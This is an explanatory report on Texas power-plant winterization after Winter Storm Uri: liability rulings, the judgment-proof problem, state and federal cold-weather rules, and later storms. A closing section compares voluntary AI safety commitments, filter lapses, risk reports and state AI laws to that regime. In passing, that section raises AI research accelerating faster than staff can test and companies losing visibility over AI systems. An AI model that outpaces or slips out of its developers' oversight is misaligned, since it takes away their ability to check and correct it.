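ERCOT is a private nonprofit corporation, but in June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that it has the state's sovereign immunity, which shields government bodies from most lawsuits. The dissenting justices objected that no statute makes ERCOT part of the government, according to a news story in Garland Journal. In March 2026, a bankruptcy judge applied the immunity again in a suit over the failure of the retailer Entrust Energy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026).

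Victims cannot sue ERCOT for counting on plants that were likely to freeze, which removes another way lawsuits might have led to better-protected plants. If they could, ERCOT would have a financial reason to check the plants more strictly. But ERCOT has no shareholders and pays its expenses from fees on electricity, so customers would have ended up paying any damages.

Luminant and other companies challenged the price order and won in an appeals court in 2023. In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, ruling that the PUCT had acted within its authority because the grid was close to collapse. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the PUCT could still recalculate the prices but does not have to. Of these rulings, only this one makes it more expensive for a generator to freeze, because an owner that sold power in advance and then failed to produce it can't get back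 what it paid at the $9,000 price.

The courts have also dismissed the claims against gas producers and electricity retailers. In a separate case, an investment firm that had bought storm victims' claims alleged that companies manipulated the gas market, but the First Court of Appeals dismissed that case too (Davidson, 2026, *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims*).

### The judgment-proof problem

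Even if generators had owed a duty to the public, many could not have paid for the harm. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets. Law and economics scholars call this the judgment-proof problem, a term from a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

Let c be the cost of care, p the probability of failure at that level of care, H the harm, and A the owner's assets. Then:

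Cost to society = c + p × H

Cost to the owner = c + p × min(H, A)

The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the assets exceed the harm, the two costs are equal and the owner makes the choice that is best for society. Otherwise, the owner ignores the part of the harm it can't pay for.

A hypothetical company's only asset is an old 100 MW gas plant worth $30 million. Winterizing it would cost $11 million, based on the estimate by Gruber and colleagues. In this example, that would lower the chance of a disastrous failure over the plant's remaining life from 20 percent to 5 percent. Dividing the low Dallas Fed figure of $80 billion in harm by the 34,000 MW that was unavailable on average gives about $2.35 million per megawatt, or $235 million for the plant.

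| Who pays for the harm | Cost without winterizing | Cost with winterizing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, all $235 million | $47 million | $22.75 million | Winterize |
| Owner, up to its $30 million in assets | $6 million | $12.5 million | Do nothing |
| Owner with no duty to the public | $0 | $11 million | Do nothing |

The harm estimate is crude, because not all of the storm's losses came from the blackouts and some plants contributed more than others, but the result does not depend on the exact figure. Winterizing lowers the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, so it is worth $11 million to anyone who would lose more than about $73 million in a failure. The owner would lose less than half that amount, while society would lose more than $73 million even if the true harm were a third of the estimate.

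The last row shows the effect of the 2023 ruling. Let d be the share of the harm that a court would make the owner pay. The owner's cost becomes:

c + p × min(d × H, A)

Without a legal duty, d is zero, and so is the second term. Immunity has the same effect for ERCOT. A company with billions of dollars in assets could pay the full $235 million, so under full liability it would choose to winterize. Without a duty, an owner's assets, large or small, make no difference to that choice.

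In practice the owner's term is near zero, not exactly zero, because the table leaves out repairs, lost sales and any debt for power sold in advance. In the earlier example of a 70-hour freeze, that debt was $63 million. A company worth $30 million could not pay all of it, so its assets limit its losses under contracts as well as in lawsuits.

### The case against wide liability

The blackouts harmed Texans unevenly, so a verdict against energy companies would have spread the victims' losses more widely. Business groups warn that making the companies pay would hurt the public. In a brief to the Texas Supreme Court, the Texas Civil Justice League argued that a $10 billion verdict would shift wealth from 23 million Texans to several thousand plaintiffs and their lawyers. That would be about $435 per person.

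Whether generators could pass on the cost of a verdict is also less clear than the brief suggests. Running costs set the price of power in most hours, and a past verdict does not change those costs. But prices would rise later if fear of lawsuits led owners to close plants or investors to stop building them.

In the example, a large company that owned the plant and winterized it would still face an expected liability of $11.75 million, more than a third of the plant's value. The company might close the plant, which would reduce the grid's capacity, or sell it to a small company with few other assets, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem.

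Lawsuits are also an expensive way to improve maintenance. Legal analysts working with Curriden estimate that energy companies, insurers and other businesses spent $400 million to $480 million on outside lawyers in five years of storm litigation. Golding and colleagues estimated that fitting all 162 gas-fired plants with the recommended equipment would cost at most $95 million, less than a quarter of that amount.

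These objections are strongest against a rule that makes a generator pay for every outage and weaker against liability for gross negligence, which the Texas Supreme Court left open for network companies. An owner who checked its heat tracing and still lost a unit would have a good defense, but one who knew its sensing lines would freeze and left them unprotected would not. Since the appeals court declined to create a duty for generators, the Legislature would probably have to create one.

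## Mandatory winterization since 2021 and its results

Texas courts found that generators owed no duty to the people who lost power, so pressure to winterize has had to come from regulators. Texas passed a law within four months of the storm, and by September 2025 FERC had approved four successive federal cold-weather standards. ERCOT has not ordered a load shed since February 2021, but no freeze since then has been nearly as severe.

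### Senate Bill 3

Senate Bill 3 became law on June 8, 2021, and took effect immediately, according to LegiScan's *TX SB3* (2021). It required the PUCT to make owners weatherize their power plants and transmission equipment, as ERCOT's *Weatherization* (2026) explains. It also gave the Railroad Commission a similar task for gas.

The engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed, shows how the Texas Legislature meant enforcement to work. The PUCT would write the rule and ERCOT would inspect plants against it, starting with the riskiest. An owner who broke the rule would get a reasonable time to fix the problem, but ERCOT would have to report the violation to the PUCT even if the owner fixed it. If the owner still did nothing, the PUCT would have to impose a penalty. An owner whose plant failed repeatedly in bad weather would have to hire an outside assessor, and the PUCT could order the owner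 to follow the assessor's advice.

The bill also required ERCOT to approve or deny every planned outage in any season. In 2011, ERCOT's rules made it accept most requests submitted more than eight days ahead.

The maximum penalty rose from $25,000 to $1,000,000 per violation per day, and the final law kept that limit. Previously, the owner of the 100 MW plant in the example earned nothing from winterizing unless a severe freeze came. Now an owner who doesn't winterize risks a fine in any winter when an inspector visits. The maximum fine for one violation for one day is twice the $500,000 that the Dallas Fed's economists gave as the highest price of the recommended equipment for a gas plant.

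### The PUCT's two stages

The PUCT wrote its rule in two stages. The first, in October 2021, required owners to apply the practices in Quanta Technology's 2012 report, which the PUCT had paid for but had not made mandatory, and to repair whatever had failed the previous winter. A senior executive had to swear that the work was complete.

The second stage, adopted in September 2022, added a temperature standard. Each plant must have protection that should keep it running at the 95th percentile minimum average 72-hour wind chill for its part of the state. The PUCT took the wind chill values from an ERCOT study of past weather.

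This standard covers wind and duration, which many owners had left out of their design temperatures before 2021. But a three-day average of 15°F can include a night close to 0°F. A standard set at the 95th percentile also leaves out the most extreme freezes on record, so a plant could comply and still be unprepared for them.

### Inspections and fines

ERCOT and Texas RE used to visit 75 to 80 units a winter and check each against its owner's plan. ERCOT now inspects more than 300 a winter against the state rule. *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (Kezell, 2026) gives the counts below. A "cure period" is the time ERCOT allows an owner to correct a violation.

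| Winter | Generators inspected | Transmission facilities inspected | Cure periods, generators | Cure periods, transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 302 | 22 | Not given | Not given |
| 2022–23 | 634 | 140 | 20 | 55 |
| 2023–24 | 341 | 129 | 11 | 1 |
| 2024–25 | 309 | 151 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025–26 | 344 | 165 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the cure periods in 2022–23 were for transmission facilities, and these almost disappeared within a year. The share of generators needing a cure period stayed at about 3 percent for two winters before it fell.

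Kezell, who directs the inspections, takes the decline as a sign of high compliance. It probably is, but an inspector on an ordinary day can see only whether a plant has the protection the rule requires. In the January 2026 storm, after a season without a cure period, ERCOT still rated ice and cold a "high" cause of trouble at gas, coal and similar plants. The main problems it listed were with air inlets, combustion and coal handling. It did not name frozen sensing lines, the typical fault in 1989, 2011 and 2021, though its categories are broad enough to include some.

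In December 2021, PUCT staff used the commission's new powers to seek about $7.5 million in penalties from eight companies that had missed the deadline for the first readiness reports. Like the cases that led to $25,000 in fines in 2018, these concerned paperwork, but the penalties sought were 300 times larger.

### The gas rule and its opt-out

Under Senate Bill 3, the state would map the gas wells, processing plants and pipelines that power plants depended on, and the Railroad Commission would require the facilities on the map to prepare for the cold.

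The Railroad Commission first had to decide which facilities counted as critical. Its 2021 proposal would have let an operator take a facility off the list by filing a form and paying $150. This would also have exempted the facility from the winterization rule, even if lawmakers had meant to cover it. State senators objected publicly that September. The final version, in November 2021, kept an exception but required evidence for it and denied it to facilities on the state's electricity supply chain map.

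The Railroad Commission's winterization rule for gas followed in August 2022. Unlike the PUCT's rule, it set no temperature that equipment had to withstand. It required operators to take measures to keep running in a weather emergency and to correct the problems that had stopped them before.

Enforcement was also weaker for gas in the Senate's version of the bill. The PUCT could fine generators directly, while the Railroad Commission had to refer uncorrected violations to the attorney general, who would sue. The maximum penalty was $1,000,000 for both, but in gas cases a court could go above $5,000 only for the most serious class of violation.

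### From a written plan to a working plant

NERC wrote its first binding cold weather requirement in response to the 2018 cold spell. It filed the requirement before investigators finished their report on the 2021 storm, and FERC approved it in August 2021. Every generator owner had to have a cold weather plan, but the requirement set no minimum temperature.

In November 2021 FERC and NERC made 28 recommendations, which called for much more demanding standards. Generator owners would have to identify and protect the parts that freeze, account for wind and freezing rain, and fix the cause after a failure. NERC responded with a separate standard, EOP-012, which it has since revised twice.

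| Standard | FERC approval | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | August 2021 | Owners must have a cold weather plan |
| EOP-012-1 | February 2023 | Plants must be able to run at a set temperature, or owners must plan repairs |
| EOP-012-2 | June 2024 | Deadlines for repairs; a defined exemption |
| EOP-012-3 | September 2025 | A list of valid exemptions, which an outside body must approve |

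Plant owners calculate the set temperature, called the Extreme Cold Weather Temperature, from hourly readings near the plant for every December, January and February since 2000. Only 0.2 percent of those readings fall below it. Those three months have about 2,160 hours, so a plant may face temperatures below the standard for about four hours in an average winter, or more than 100 hours over 26 winters. Cold hours cluster, and in Texas many of those hours probably fell within a few days in February 2021.

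The temperature record also begins too late to include the freezes of 1983 and 1989. The binding standard is therefore less strict for new plants than the 2011 advice to design for the record low, but owners can no longer choose their own design temperature.

The standard is stricter for new plants. A unit that starts commercial operation on or after October 1, 2027 must be able to run for 12 hours at its Extreme Cold Weather Temperature in a 20 mph wind. The standard sets no wind speed or duration for older units, and an owner whose unit falls short can file a corrective action plan instead. Units that do not normally run below freezing are exempt.

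In Texas, the federal standard applies alongside the state rule. ERCOT inspects for the PUCT, and Texas RE audits for NERC. Texas RE's *EOP-012 Update* explains that auditors look for a list of components likely to freeze, so they can check that each is protected.

### How "reasonable cost" entered the standard

The first version of EOP-012 let owners skip a repair by declaring a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, and the owners decided what counted as one. FERC approved that version in February 2023 but told NERC to tighten it.

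NERC's second version formally named the exemption a Generator Cold Weather Constraint and defined it using phrases such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices". An owner could therefore weigh the cost of a repair against its own idea of good business, much as owners had done under the voluntary guideline.

In June 2024 FERC approved the second version as an improvement, before the first had taken effect. But it ordered NERC to remove every reference to cost and use "objective, unambiguous, and auditable terms". It also told NERC to check each exemption, so that owners could not use one to avoid the standard, and to shorten the deadlines for repairs. It gave NERC nine months to make these changes.

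Industry voters then rejected two drafts. NERC's board invoked its special authority in January 2025, and NERC filed EOP-012-3 that April. FERC approved it on September 18, 2025. NERC had proposed to wait at least three months after approval, but FERC put the standard into force on October 1, in time for the winter.

### What owners can still claim

EOP-012-3 replaced the cost language with a list. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) describes the main grounds for an exemption:

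- Freeze protection would void a warranty or exceed the manufacturer's design limits.
- It would cut the unit's capacity by more than 3 percent, or by another amount that a grid operator or planner supports.
- It would make the owner close the unit early without an acceptable replacement, or abandon a new one.
- The unit will retire within three years.
- The unit is a wind turbine of an older design that cannot operate at low temperatures.

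The exemption no longer uses the word "cost," but its early-closure ground still depends on money. Generators have a serious argument for that ground, because a plant that closes when a retrofit is too expensive can't run in a freeze or in August. The exemption exists for plants like the $30 million one in the earlier example, which faces an $11 million bill.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted FERC to remove this ground. It argued that checking a claim would require reviewing a company's finances and lead to subjective decisions, and that owners had had plenty of notice. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents grid operators, agreed that the test was subjective and asked for clear rules on evidence. The objection is sound because the owner knows far more than the regulator about whether a plant would really close.

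NERC replied that claims can be audited even when their facts differ, and FERC did not change the list. After four years of revisions, FERC thought owners needed a settled standard more than a slightly better one. But it ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on how many exemptions owners request, how many they get, and why.

The standard's biggest practical gap is wind power. Turbines can qualify for an exemption if they were built before October 2029 and entered service before October 2031, so the standard will do little for years about ice on blades, a major cause of ERCOT's generation losses in 2021.

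The rules on repeat failures are stronger. If a unit freezes at or above its Extreme Cold Weather Temperature, the owner must fix the cause before the following December. The owner must also check its other units for the same weakness within 12 months, and has up to three years after the failure to repair them. No such duty existed between the 1989 and 2011 freezes, and many units that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

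FERC estimates that the latest revision adds four hours of paperwork a year for each of 1,314 owners, or about $254 per owner. The estimate excludes the cost of heat tracing.

### Texas freezes since 2021

ERCOT compares storms using a severity factor and the highest share of its dispatchable capacity that was out of service at once. Dispatchable plants can run on demand and are mainly gas, coal and nuclear units. The figures exclude wind, solar and batteries.

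Vegas (2026) gave ERCOT's board one set of severity factors in the February 2026 *CEO Update*. In April, Kezell used much higher factors for the three latest storms.

| Storm | Began | Severity, February version | Severity, April version | Peak share out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri | Feb. 12, 2021 | 2,886.5 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| Landon | Feb. 4, 2022 | 323.5 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
| Elliott | Dec. 23, 2022 | 763 | 763 | 18.6% |
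| Heather | Jan. 15, 2024 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo | Jan. 20, 2025 | 209 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston | Feb. 20, 2025 | 186 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| Fern | Jan. 25, 2026 | 387 | 722 | 7.1% |

ERCOT shed no load in any later storm, even though demand in some of them was higher than during Uri. During Elliott, demand reached 74,525 MW, still the December record according to ERCOT (2026). Texas RE (2026) lists a new winter record of about 80,500 MW, set in February 2025 during Kingston. That was more than the 76,819 MW that Texans would have used on February 15, 2021 if the power had stayed on.

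Fern, the latest storm, brought several days of cold to the whole ERCOT region and snow and ice to its northern half. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the grid operator issued no emergency alert and no appeal to save power. Falling trees and ice on power lines caused some local outages.

The grid had one difficult night after a large generating unit in Central Texas tripped on January 25, overloading lines between San Antonio and Houston. ERCOT declared a local transmission emergency that lasted about 13 hours. It relieved the lines with mobile generators and Braunig 3, an old gas unit it was paying to stay open.

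### How much the rules explain

The comparison between Elliott and Heather is the best evidence that the rules worked. Heather was more than 50 percent more severe by ERCOT's measure, yet the share of capacity out of service was 44 percent lower. Elliott arrived only weeks after the deadline for the PUCT's second stage, while owners had been under the temperature standard for a full year when Heather arrived.

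Heather is the safer comparison until ERCOT settles how it scores these storms. Elliott and Fern would be an even better pair based on the April table, where their severity was similar, and the outage share fell by more than 60 percent from Elliott to Fern. But in the February table, Fern was only half as severe as Elliott.

ERCOT now brings plants online sooner before a storm, which could explain some of the lower outage share, since a unit that is already running keeps its own pipes warm. Batteries, solar farms and lower demand cannot explain it, because ERCOT leaves them out of the calculation.

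Batteries and low demand did much more than winterization to keep the power on during Winter Storm Fern. Before the storm, ERCOT had raised its reserves and changed its market to make better use of batteries. Demand was then below forecast because clouds kept parts of the state warmer than expected and schools and businesses closed. Inside Climate News' *Texas' Grid Holds Up During Winter Weather* credits both winterization and the new plants and batteries, and calls Fern much milder than the 2021 storm. Latitude Media's *Armed with new batteries and winterized plants, ERCOT survives Fern* also credits state mandates with helping gas plants and wind turbines cope better with ice.

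Batteries would be less useful in a repeat of 2021. Most Texas batteries hold no more than a few hours of output, while the 2021 load shed lasted about 70 hours, and they can recharge only if other plants have power to spare.

There is less evidence on gas. During Fern, pipelines restricted deliveries, as they usually do in cold spells, and ERCOT kept 340 MW running through a service that pays plants to hold backup fuel. That is about a twentieth of the capacity that fuel shortages had taken offline on the evening of February 16, 2021. The service helped during Fern but would replace little of the lost capacity if gas production collapsed again.

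Texas also did better than its neighbours in December 2022. Winter Storm Elliott took 90,500 MW of generation offline across the Eastern Interconnection, and utilities in the Southeast shed 5,400 MW of load, according to Power Magazine. Texas had a binding winterization rule by then, while the federal requirement for a cold-weather plan was not yet in force. But the Southeast had different weather and a different mix of power plants, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the Texas rule worked.

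These results call for caution because ERCOT's losses to frozen equipment also shrank under voluntary guidance between 2011 and January 2018, then were larger than ever in February 2021. The table shows a similar decline since 2021, and it too comes from freezes much milder than the one that February.

The mandatory rules give more reason to expect this improvement to last. Before 2021, an owner could let its heat tracing corrode without breaking any rule. Owners now face inspections, a temperature standard and large fines for violations. The rules probably account for much of the drop in plant failures and a smaller part of the absence of blackouts.

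### Close to the edge

Performance has improved less clearly across the rest of the country. Power Magazine reports that unplanned outages in the freezes of January 2025 still peaked at 71,022 MW across the Eastern and Texas grids, though operators shed no load. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies during Fern and the weeks after it, two of them at the highest level. Testifying as NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that demand was growing faster than supply and called Fern a near miss.

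In September 2026 FERC and NERC published their review of the early 2026 storms. Howland (2026) reported that unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during the 2025/26 winter storms. But FERC described the outages as comparable in size to those of January 2025, which suggests that most of the improvement came earlier. FERC credited the improvement to the new standards, earlier commitments by generators, lessons from past storms, and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made extra capacity available. Robb said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

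NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of winter capacity was under a corrective action plan, and that most exemptions went to wind and solar units whose owners said no commercially viable fix existed. Forced outages that winter, the first under the EOP-012 standard, were in line with past winters. This doesn't show that the standard failed, because the data cover only its first winter and a whole season's outages include many that have nothing to do with cold.

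NERC also wanted to check whether some owners in the South had calculated their Extreme Cold Weather Temperature correctly. An owner that sets this temperature too high can pass an audit with too little protection. For now, NERC is monitoring the calculation without fully enforcing it.

Walton (2026) reported in November that NERC had found most generators ready for extreme cold, though Robb still saw "serious reliability risks" in winter.

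Demand is adding to those risks in Texas. KRGV's *Texas power grid weathered another winter storm* reports that state officials expect data centers and a growing population to cause a massive increase in demand over the next five years.

A study for the Natural Gas Council, an industry group, credits the gas companies' own reforms for much of the success during Fern. But according to Developments Today's *Post-Uri reforms showed progress, not closure*, the study also warns that the hardest test may still be ahead.

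## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

Texas plant owners worked under voluntary advice for a decade before lawmakers and federal regulators replaced it with rules. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier models, also began with voluntary promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any they could not make safe. Until January 2026, no US law required them to publish such promises or keep them.

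The Texas record suggests five questions to ask about any voluntary safety scheme.

| Question | Winterization in Texas before 2021 |
|---|---|
| Is the target defined? | No. NERC's guideline set no minimum temperature |
| Does an outsider check it? | Partly. ERCOT visited some plants but compared each with its owner's own plan |
| Does a breach cost anything? | Only a missed filing deadline or a failure to deliver power did |
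| Who grants exceptions? | The owner |
| Does it last once attention fades? | Not after 1989, and only at some plants after 2011 |

If a scheme doesn't define its standard, inspectors have nothing to measure a plant against and regulators can't fine anyone for failing to meet it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), made eight promises to the White House. Nine more companies signed later. The promises included having outsiders test major models and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

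At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how the company would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risk they could not keep below the thresholds. The governments at the summit let each company choose its thresholds, much as NERC let each plant owner decide what counted as severe weather.

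### How researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight commitments. The average score was 52 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

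These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it got a zero. The PUCT had the same difficulty in 2012, when it could not tell from its files which generators had prepared for winter. The researchers blamed both the companies and the design of the promises, which were often vaguely worded and included no way to monitor what the companies did.

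*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a framework combining the best existing practices of all 12 would have scored 52 percent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified which AI capabilities would make them pause development. Some of the low scores probably reflect how hard AI risk still is to measure, since the criteria came from industries with much longer engineering records.

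### Promises missed, rewritten and kept

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse much like the one at a Texas plant where staff had unplugged oil heaters and forgotten them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a previous risk rating after finding it.

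In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosures, Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal them all. Anthropic deserves credit for its openness. But the safeguard already existed and someone only needed to check that it was on, which an outside inspector could have done within those 11 months.

Other companies have published safety documents late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety document until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one that August.

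Companies have also revised their safety commitments. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The current policy separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

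Both companies had a reason, because a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But each can now excuse itself from the promise. Plant owners could do the same under the first version of the federal temperature standard, which let them declare their own "commercial" constraints.

Outside testers have also needed the company's consent for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. But in December a British minister wrote that the government's AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before release.

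Some companies have kept costly promises. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections its policy prescribed for models that could help someone make weapons, although it had not established that the model was that capable. A question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, but the minister's answer did not confirm the decision. If Anthropic did pause, it gave up more than it had in 2025, because a delay costs a company sales, while adding safeguards to a released model usually costs much less.

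### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

AI companies use their own models to do AI research. If the models speed up that work enough, their abilities could grow faster than staff can test them. Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration in AI progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic meets it by observing or expecting as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, so buying more computers is not enough. Anthropic would also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, but it considers that some way off.

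Between August and November 2026, the company and an outside evaluator described the pace in quite different terms.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Filing for its share offering | The company might recognize a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had recognized an acceleration late in the past |
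| November 5 | Outside assessment | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Safety document for the Claude Mythos 5.2 model | This model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" |

The last two entries are compatible, because the safety document covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall pace.

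The outside evaluator was Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. It read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the August report's figures.

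In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

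METR also made its own measurement, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

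A plant's staff can check a temperature limit with a thermometer, but whether Anthropic has met this threshold depends on which models and tests the analyst includes. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be well short of doubling, and at 1.9 times it would be close. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, under the 1.9 estimate, AI alone raised the pace by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

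Google has two similar thresholds for AI research. The safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch (2026). Google assessed its own model, as Anthropic did in the August report.

### What outside review added

Without METR, the public would not have known that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public, or that an independent measurement gave a rate close to the threshold.

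METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of only 16 staff members, and METR's previous research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public.

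The terms of review also improved. In October 2025 the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's first risk report of this kind, working from drafts and other material the company shared (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In early 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that examined the AI agents each company used internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

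*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published that October, drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. For the November work, METR had far more access and the right to disclose any removals by Anthropic.

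### What the redactions withheld

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic in November redacted a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which matter because Anthropic's decision that it had met the threshold rests on what it expects from those models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it also includes an analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

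A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, signed by its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that commercial secrecy justified withholding the material from the public but not from the committee.

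Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of what speeds up AI research could help less careful competitors. But the company under scrutiny also decides what the public can see. After the 2011 freeze, FERC and NERC collected the companies' data and wrote their own report, whereas METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

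### What crossing the threshold changed

Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop or slow down after meeting the threshold. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems, strengthen its security research, and report on its progress. These measures are useful, but Anthropic can revise them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

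Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold appeared in the share offering documents. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors, which may help explain why the wording in the offering documents changed twice in 15 days.

### Which gaps the state laws close

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and from 2028 it will be the first state law to require yearly independent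 audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Gap in the voluntary promises | What the state laws change |
|---|---|
| Each company defines its own target | Little. Developers must publish a framework but still choose the thresholds |
| No required outside check | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028; California and New York do not |
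| A breach costs nothing | Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| Companies excuse themselves | California developers must publish changes to their frameworks with reasons, but need nobody's approval |
| Attention fades | The duties continue every year until a legislature repeals them |

The California law is most like the first federal cold weather requirement of August 2021, which required every generator to have a plan but set no temperature it had to withstand. The California law goes further in that the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to promise less. Illinois's auditors may have the same trouble as ERCOT's visitors did before 2021 if they can only check a company against a framework it wrote itself.

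The fines are also small for companies of this size. In Texas, a $1 million fine can cost a gas plant's owner more than the recommended equipment would. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.001 percent of that. The damage to its reputation from a published violation could hurt it more than the fine, especially now that its shares trade publicly.

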